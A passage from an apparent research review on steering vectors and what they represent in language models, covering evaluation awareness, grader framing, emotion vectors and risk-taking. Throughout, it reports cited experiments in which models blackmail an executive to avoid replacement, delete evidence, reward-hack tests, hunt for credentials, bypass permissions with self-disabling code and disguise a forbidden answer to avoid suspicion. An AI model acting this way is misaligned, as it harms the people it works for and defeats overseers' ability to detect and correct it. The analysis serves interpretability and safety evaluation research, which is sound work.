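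| View of the test's purpose | Rises | No change | "Yes", but with a different purpose | Falls |
| Safety behaviour | Rises | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Reasoning in general | Rises | Rises | Erratic | Rises |

Examining only the responses that never mention a test separates the talk explanation from the other four. Steering the model in situations it already thinks are real separates weakened safety behaviour from a changed belief or a changed view of the purpose. Asking the model about the situation separates those last two from each other. Reversing the vector separates general disturbance from the other explanations, but only if the model misbehaves often enough without steering for the rate to fall. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on the honeypots without steering, so reversing its vectors would have shown nothing.

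A vector may work in several of these ways at once, in which case the results will match no single row. The most useful missing experiment is probably to apply the testing-versus-conversation vector to harmful requests that Opus 4.6 takes to be real. If cooperation rose there as well, loss of suspicion could not explain the increase.

### Belief and talk

One response from Sonnet 4.5 suggests that steering does more than stop the model from saying it is being tested. The model plays an assistant at a company that has been improperly sharing trade secrets with students, and it can delete the evidence while nobody is logging its actions. Without steering, it refused. After Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, it deleted the files. The unsteered response did not mention a test, so steering could not have worked here by removing such a mention. But the steered model did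 not discuss the ethics of the deletion, which was unusual even for misaligned responses. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have degraded the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without much thought.

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to test more directly how its statements about being tested affect its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite two such experiments. In one, adding or removing these statements changed how often models took covert actions, but in the other it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

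Steering along a direction can change how much a model talks about tests even when the direction doesn't predict such talk in the unsteered model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, all six directions separated test prompts from ordinary conversations reasonably well. Across prompts from an honesty test, however, the correlation between the direction's reading and a rating of how clearly the response showed evaluation awareness never exceeded 0.19. In four models, it was no higher than for random directions.

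At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no stated awareness, so there was little variation to predict, which makes the low correlations less surprising. Steering along the directions could still raise the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Heidari and colleagues report that, for three of the four models they steered, the rating rose when they moved towards the evaluation side, as expected. A rise or fall in mentions is therefore not enough to show that a vector carries the belief behind the mentions a model makes without steering.

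### Models trained to reveal their belief

Researchers don't know whether an ordinary model suspects it is being tested in a given conversation. They can train a model to show this suspicion in some harmless way and then check whether steering works.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, notes in computer code about the kind of data it handles, during tests but not in ordinary use. A steering vector then made the model write code during tests as it would in ordinary use. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so weakened safety behaviour can't explain the change. The researchers had also built the vector from the original model, before it learned to connect tests with type hints. This is good evidence that an evaluation vector can change behaviour by changing the model's view of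 its situation, though the training may have linked the two more strongly than in an ordinary model.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a signal that would work outside programming. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe they are in a test. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers then tried to change how often it used the symbol, by telling it whether it was in a test or by steering with a vector from the 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol.

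| Prompts | No intervention | Told "not a test" | Steered away from tests | Told "a test" | Steered towards tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 40.8 |
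| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |

Steering reduced the model's use of the symbol on most sets of prompts, but had the smallest effect on those where the symbol was most common. On the exam questions, nine in ten answers still contained it after steering, compared with one in a thousand after the model was told plainly that this was not a test. If steering also leaves much of the evaluation awareness in place in other models, estimates of their misbehaviour will be too low.

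The belief that the symbol expresses is less clear. Donnelly and colleagues compared the trained model's use of the symbol with the original model's reasoning on the same prompts. The trained model tended to use the symbol where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where the original model had suspected someone of testing its behaviour (−0.09). In the set of scenarios that includes blackmail, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of responses, even after the model was told it was in a test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the suspicion that matters most in honeypots.

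Existing methods also could not reliably predict when the symbol would appear. When the researchers read the steering direction just before the model began to reason, its median score across four sets of prompts was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) continued the use of contrasting prompts, and a direction from it scored at most 0.56. The best activation oracle reached 0.632. That score makes it harder to trust an oracle's estimate of how much awareness remains after steering, though Donnelly and colleagues tested a different model on different prompts.

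### Format and context

The steering direction scored 0.931 on the reasoning problems, but a direction that tracked only the prompts' wording could have done as well. Every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973.

Smaller models seem to rely heavily on such cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models whether a prompt came from a test and sorted the reasons they gave. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format (such as multiple-choice options) or artificial details (such as invented websites). Near 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a known test or working out the prompt's purpose.

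The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to it in two models from the same family. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This supports the view that larger models rely less on isolated cues and more on the whole prompt, although two models are a small sample.

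They then took 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests and tried to change the answer to "deployment". Rewriting the prompts to remove suspicious wording succeeded 48.2% of the time on average, steering 27.0%, and both together 70.5%. If the two methods succeeded independently, we would expect a combined success rate of $1 - (1 - 0.482)(1 - 0.270) \approx 62\%$. The slightly higher figure suggests that the methods complement each other, and that neither removes everything the models use to recognise a test. They measured only how the models classified the prompts, so these figures don't show whether the models would also have behaved differently.

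Other cues come from the task or the instructions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in workplace scenarios depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Researchers who steer with a vector built from one kind of cue should therefore check that the vector also works when the model recognises the test from a different kind of cue.

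### Who will grade the answer

Even when a model assigns full probability to its answer being judged, its behaviour can depend on who the judge is. Smith reports that in GLM-5, vectors that changed the apparent purpose of a test, such as from measuring safety to measuring ability, seemed at least as effective as vectors that suppressed awareness of being tested.

Researchers studying Qwen3.6-27B in 2026 found a similar effect when they varied the grader. They built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die or to leak secrets in workplace scenarios, and steering towards the human made it less willing. Both prompts in each pair said that the answer would be evaluated, so the vector was not intended to contrast a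 test with ordinary use.

The prompts also differed in what the grader would reward, since the script checked whether an answer was correct and the human judged its overall quality. Another researcher ran a quick follow-up with prompts that varied the grader and the standard separately, and removed from each vector its overlap with the other. In each table cell, the first figure is for steering towards the human or overall quality, and the second is for steering towards the script or correctness. The last column measures how much answers exploited a flawed grading rule at the expense of general quality.

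| Vector | Let someone die | Leaked secrets | Exploited the grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Grader only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Standard only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

The standard part of the original vector seems to produce most of its effect on leaking, and the grader part most of its effect on exploiting the grading rule. Both parts affect whether the model lets someone die. A single name such as "automated grading" therefore obscures two properties that influence different behaviours.

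The random vector also changed the leaking rate by 46 points, depending on its sign. The follow-up used only one random vector, so it can't show how often unrelated vectors have effects this large. Attributing the grading vectors' effect on leaking to what the prompts said would require a comparison with many unrelated vectors. The same is true of the evaluation vectors' effect on blackmail in GLM-5.

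## Emotion and risk-taking vectors as a test case

An emotion is hard to isolate because it usually comes with a situation that provokes it. A story about a desperate character, for example, is usually also about someone running out of options. A vector built from such stories may represent the situation as well as the emotion, and either could change how a model behaves. Vectors for personality traits have a related problem, because the way a model describes a trait may not match the choices it makes.

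### How Anthropic built the emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and extracted the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

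Before steering, the researchers checked what the vectors respond to. Across a large collection of documents, each vector activated most strongly on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In another test, a user said how much Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell, both measured just before the model's reply. The "afraid" vector therefore responds to more than frightening words. But a vector for danger would have shown the same increase, because the danger grew along with the reason to be afraid.

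Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this part of the work on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and found the same main effects, including the response to changed numbers. The vectors are therefore not unique to Claude. The replication is weaker evidence that they represent the concepts they are named after, because repeating a method can also repeat its confounds.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

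Anthropic's first steering experiment tested the model's preferences between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The emotion readings strongly predicted which activity the model preferred, and pleasant emotions were associated with the preferred activities. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option also increased its preference for that option.

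The second experiment used blackmail scenarios like the one for GLM-5. In one, the executive in charge of replacing the model is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." Moderate steering with "anger" also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

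In the third experiment, the model faced programming tasks whose requirements it could meet only by reward hacking, in this case exploiting a flaw in the tests. The "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects, which is evidence against the edits simply damaging the model. The vectors also don't merely measure how unpleasant an emotion is, because subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, as adding "desperate" did. The change in the blackmail rate is weaker evidence that the vectors represent the emotions they are named after, because a vector about bookshelves could change the rate in GLM-5. The "anger" vector provides better evidence because it changed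 the kind of harm the model did, in a way that fits anger better than calculation, although the researchers may not have predicted this.

### Peaceful vectors and deleted files

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, reports a result that seems to point the other way. The researchers studied destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without permission or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut real transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue each one many times.

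They steered with a large panel of vectors and found three groups with reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More |
| Negative emotions ("frustration", "paranoia") | More | Fewer |
| Personas with rigour ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer |

The researchers had generally found that the model was less likely to act destructively if it deliberated first. They suggest that positive emotions push it to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, just as people in a bad mood may ruminate and feel less able to act.

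The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive readings were higher, and negative and rigour readings lower, before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar transcripts. But the model stopped to think in all the harmless continuations, so the comparison can't show whether the readings track destructiveness or only the absence of deliberation.

### Whether the effect belongs to emotion or deliberation

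Suppose the model acts destructively in 10% of continuations when it deliberates and in 50% when it doesn't. If steering reduces how often it deliberates from 60% to 40% of continuations, the overall rate of destructive actions rises from 26% to 34%. A vector could have this effect without making the model any more willing to delete files after deliberating.

Comparing the two rates before and after steering wouldn't settle the question, because steering may also change which situations prompt the model to think. A better test would give the model the same written thoughts in every run and start steering only afterwards. If the "peaceful" vector still increased destructive actions, some of its effect would not come from changes to the written deliberation.

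If the effect disappeared, the vector might still represent peacefulness. Peacefulness could reduce deliberation and so lead to more destructive actions, in which case the emotion would cause the whole effect. Alternatively, the vector might also represent a separate readiness to proceed, because characters in peaceful stories seldom stop to weigh up dangers. The edit would then be fat-handed, changing both the emotion and something else that affects the outcome. More simply, the vector might lower the probability of the token that opens a block of deliberation.

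The persona vectors make a shared component more plausible. Adding the analytical persona had the same two effects as adding paranoia, even though being analytical is not a negative emotion. To test this, researchers could remove from the emotion vectors the component they share with the rigour personas and steer with the remainder. They would also need unrelated vectors for comparison, and Anthropic does not describe any for this experiment.

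### Features that both suggest and prevent an action

Steering towards the representation of a bad action can make the action less likely. In one coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. As it searched, a sparse-autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active.

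Anthropic replayed the session while steering with this feature. Adding it strongly reduced the search for credentials, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting it also reduced the search, but in those runs the model didn't consider looking in memory and continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the bad action more common, and adding more led to refusal.

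The researchers conclude that these features encode both the idea of the action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, and a negative connotation, which can lead to refusal. They point out that the ten emotion vectors closest to the unsafe-code feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. However, the cosines for these three were only 0.13, so each of them accounts for about 1.7% of the feature's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also resemble one another, so the ten are not independent evidence.

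The refusals are better evidence. A researcher who recorded only the rate of credential searches would have seen it fall whether the vector was added or subtracted, and might have concluded that any disturbance stopped the model. Recording what the model did in place of searching revealed two different effects. Reversing a vector can therefore wrongly suggest general disturbance if the vector carries two things that push the behaviour in opposite directions.

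### Emotions or the situations that go with them

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the emotion vectors may track situations. On this account, a model represents how constrained it is, whether anyone is monitoring it, how many options remain and whether it can undo its actions. It then writes what would come next in a text about such a situation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories captures part of this representation. Steering with the "desperate" vector would work because that vector resembles the representation of an agent with few options left.

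The idea would explain why paranoia and perfectionism have the same effect, since both suit a situation that calls for care. It would also explain why negative emotions reduced destructive actions in one set of experiments while desperation increased cheating in another. An agent acts decisively when it has a clear path, which people tend to describe in positive terms, and looks for an illegitimate path when it has no legitimate one.

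In one of the task-failure episodes in the Mythos Preview system card, the emotion readings follow the situation closely. The model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved as stated. The "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts, fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked again when the model doubted that this would work. As the model presented its final, incorrect proof, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose. Peiris regards satisfaction with a wrong proof as anomalous if the vectors represent emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so an emotion could produce the same readings.

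In the Mythos Preview card's preference tests, the emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model. Their correlations with how pleasant the emotion was ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the readings tracked engagement more than positive feeling. The earlier result for Sonnet 4.5, in which pleasant emotions went with preferred activities, may therefore not hold in general.

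### Composed cheating

Peiris also relies on an odd result from the reward-hacking experiment. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted "calm", Sonnet 4.5 cheated more and filled its reasoning with capitalised outbursts. When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. Peiris argues that if desperation drove the cheating, more desperation should have made the model visibly desperate.

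This is hard to explain on either account. Under the situational hypothesis, the vector works because running out of options and desperate language appear together in the training data, so adding the vector should also produce some of that language. Peiris later cites the result as a case in which steering changed the tone but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Anthropic found.

On the functional-emotions account, training may have taught the model to sound composed without removing the effect of desperation on its choices, just as a person can make a desperate decision in a level voice. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could do this. However, if the account treats both agitated and composed cheating as signs of desperation, the tone of the output can't be evidence for it. The composed cheating does show that a monitor looking for emotional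 language could miss the vector's effect.

### What can be said for functional emotions

A defender of functional emotions can accept that the vectors respond to situations. Fear is partly a response to danger, and desperation is partly a response to having no good options, so a representation that didn't respond to these things would hardly count as fear or desperation. On this view, the representation is emotional because of its role: it responds to many kinds of threat or failure, whether they face the model, a character or a user, and it affects preferences, choices and often expression. The view is also consistent with two negative emotions having opposite effects, because nervous people tend to hold back and desperate people take chances.

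Peiris objects that assigning a different emotion to each kind of misbehaviour makes the hypothesis difficult to falsify. The objection is fair if researchers assign the emotions after seeing the results, but the situational hypothesis has the same weakness, because almost any behaviour fits some description of the situation. Both hypotheses would be easier to test if their supporters said in advance which vectors should increase a behaviour and which should reduce it.

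Some evidence also supports an emotional component that does not depend on the situation in the prompt. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) guided a model to express different emotions in response to texts without emotion words. The researchers then identified the neurons and attention heads involved. Adjusting these components directly produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, more than prompting or ordinary steering did. Because the inputs were controlled, the paper attributes the differences in activations to the mechanism for emotion. However, these differences could also reflect the request to write in a certain style. The test also measured expression, so it doesn't show what made Sonnet 4.5 cheat.

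### Peiris's cross-check

To decide between the hypotheses, Peiris proposes reading the emotion vectors during two episodes of concealment in the Mythos Preview card. In one, the model inserted code into a configuration file to get around its permissions, and designed the code to disable itself after running. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, and submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic studied both episodes with autoencoder features and an activation oracle, but reported no emotion readings for them.

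Autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes. Peiris argues that if the emotion readings stayed flat, emotion vectors would be unable to measure the representations that matter for safety. The reverse check would apply autoencoder features to the episodes of task failure. If features for cheating became active before or together with the "desperate" vector, Peiris would interpret desperation as a correlate of the situation rather than the cause of the cheating.

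These checks would show how well emotion vectors work as a monitor, but they are less useful for establishing what the vectors represent. A model could conceal something without any emotion on one occasion and still cheat out of desperation on another. Active emotion readings wouldn't rule out the situational hypothesis, which also predicts them wherever the situation resembles an emotional one. Even the order of events is uncertain evidence, because a model might think of cheating early but not act on the thought until desperation makes it do so. Peiris acknowledges that finding the right description of the representations would require further interventions.

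A more direct test would separate the emotion from the situation in the stories. Some characters would run out of options but stay calm, and others would feel desperate even though they had an easy solution. If every combination were equally common, researchers could build one vector for desperation and another for a lack of options, then compare their effects on cheating.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes monitoring that combines emotion probes with a tool that translates activations into words. Because the probes selected the transcripts that the second tool then helped to interpret, this is not the comparison Peiris asked for. An episode with flat emotion readings would come up only if something else had flagged it.

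A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a case in which the model copied a reference solution and passed this off as good engineering. The probe could be responding to something other than boredom, although one example chosen from many transcripts is weak evidence. Anthropic also found no autoencoder features for awareness of being graded, even though its other tools had detected that awareness. A flat reading in Peiris's test could likewise mean that the tool missed something.

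### What a model reports and what it chooses

Measuring two outcomes under the same edit can reveal more about a vector than measuring one. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both their self-reported appetite for risk and their choices.

Two tasks from psychology measured the models' behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, with each card bringing a gain or a loss. In the other, it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. Self-reports came from two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. The models did the tasks and answered the questionnaires separately, so that neither could influence the other.

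The researchers built vectors with nine methods, grouped into four families by the source of the examples. They measured each vector's swing, the difference between the results of adding and subtracting it, and divided it by the standard deviation of the swings from random directions. They counted an effect only if it exceeded about 3.5 of these standard deviations. The table gives the median swings.

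| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Stronger steering didn't change this. A researcher using only questionnaires would have had good evidence that a vector represented risk-taking, even though it had no detectable effect on behaviour.

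Only the vectors from instructions moved both outcomes, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as quantities, task wording and answer formats. One instruction told the model to flip "as many cards as possible", so the vector could have pushed the model towards larger numbers in general. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer passed the threshold at any strength. The correction may go too far, because a model takes more risk in this task by turning over more cards, so removing the quantity cue may also remove some of the risk-taking effect being tested.

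The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same correction, so a preference for large numbers can't explain most of it. But only 7% of their effect carried over to the other task, and a general appetite for risk should have carried over much better. The researchers built these vectors by comparing card layouts on which the model would turn over many cards with layouts on which it would turn over few. The layouts on which it would turn over many probably offered better odds, so steering may have made a layout look safer without making the model any bolder. Peiris suspects the same confusion of situation and disposition in the emotion vectors.

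### What the split shows about content

If a vector carries a disposition that drives both self-report and behaviour, editing it should change both. When only self-report changes, the vector might not carry the disposition, or the model's choices might not depend on what it carries. The vector could still represent the idea of a risk-taking person, which the model uses to answer questionnaires. The name "risk-taking disposition" would then be wrong, even though the vector is related to risk.

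Another result casts doubt on the more modest name too. Kocielnik and colleagues removed everything the description vectors shared with the other vectors that changed self-report, including those from personality profiles. Only 7% of the description vectors' effect on self-report remained, so most of it didn't come from anything unique to the descriptions of risk-takers.

Self-reports and choices also depended on largely separate directions. The choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on behaviour after everything they shared with the self-report vectors was removed. In people, too, willingness to take risks varies from one area of life to another. These results come from mid-sized models making single decisions, and larger models acting over many steps might connect self-reports and choices more closely.

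One might hope that agreement between self-report and behaviour would at least be good evidence of a common disposition. To test how easily such agreement can arise, the researchers combined a vector $B$ that moved behaviour with a vector $S$ that moved self-report:

$$v \propto (1-\beta)\,B + s\,\beta\,S, \qquad s = \pm 1.$$

With $s = +1$, the models' statements and choices moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With $s = -1$, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model's description of itself might become more cautious while its choices became riskier. The same two vectors produced both results, and the agreement at $s = +1$ came from the researchers' choice of sign.
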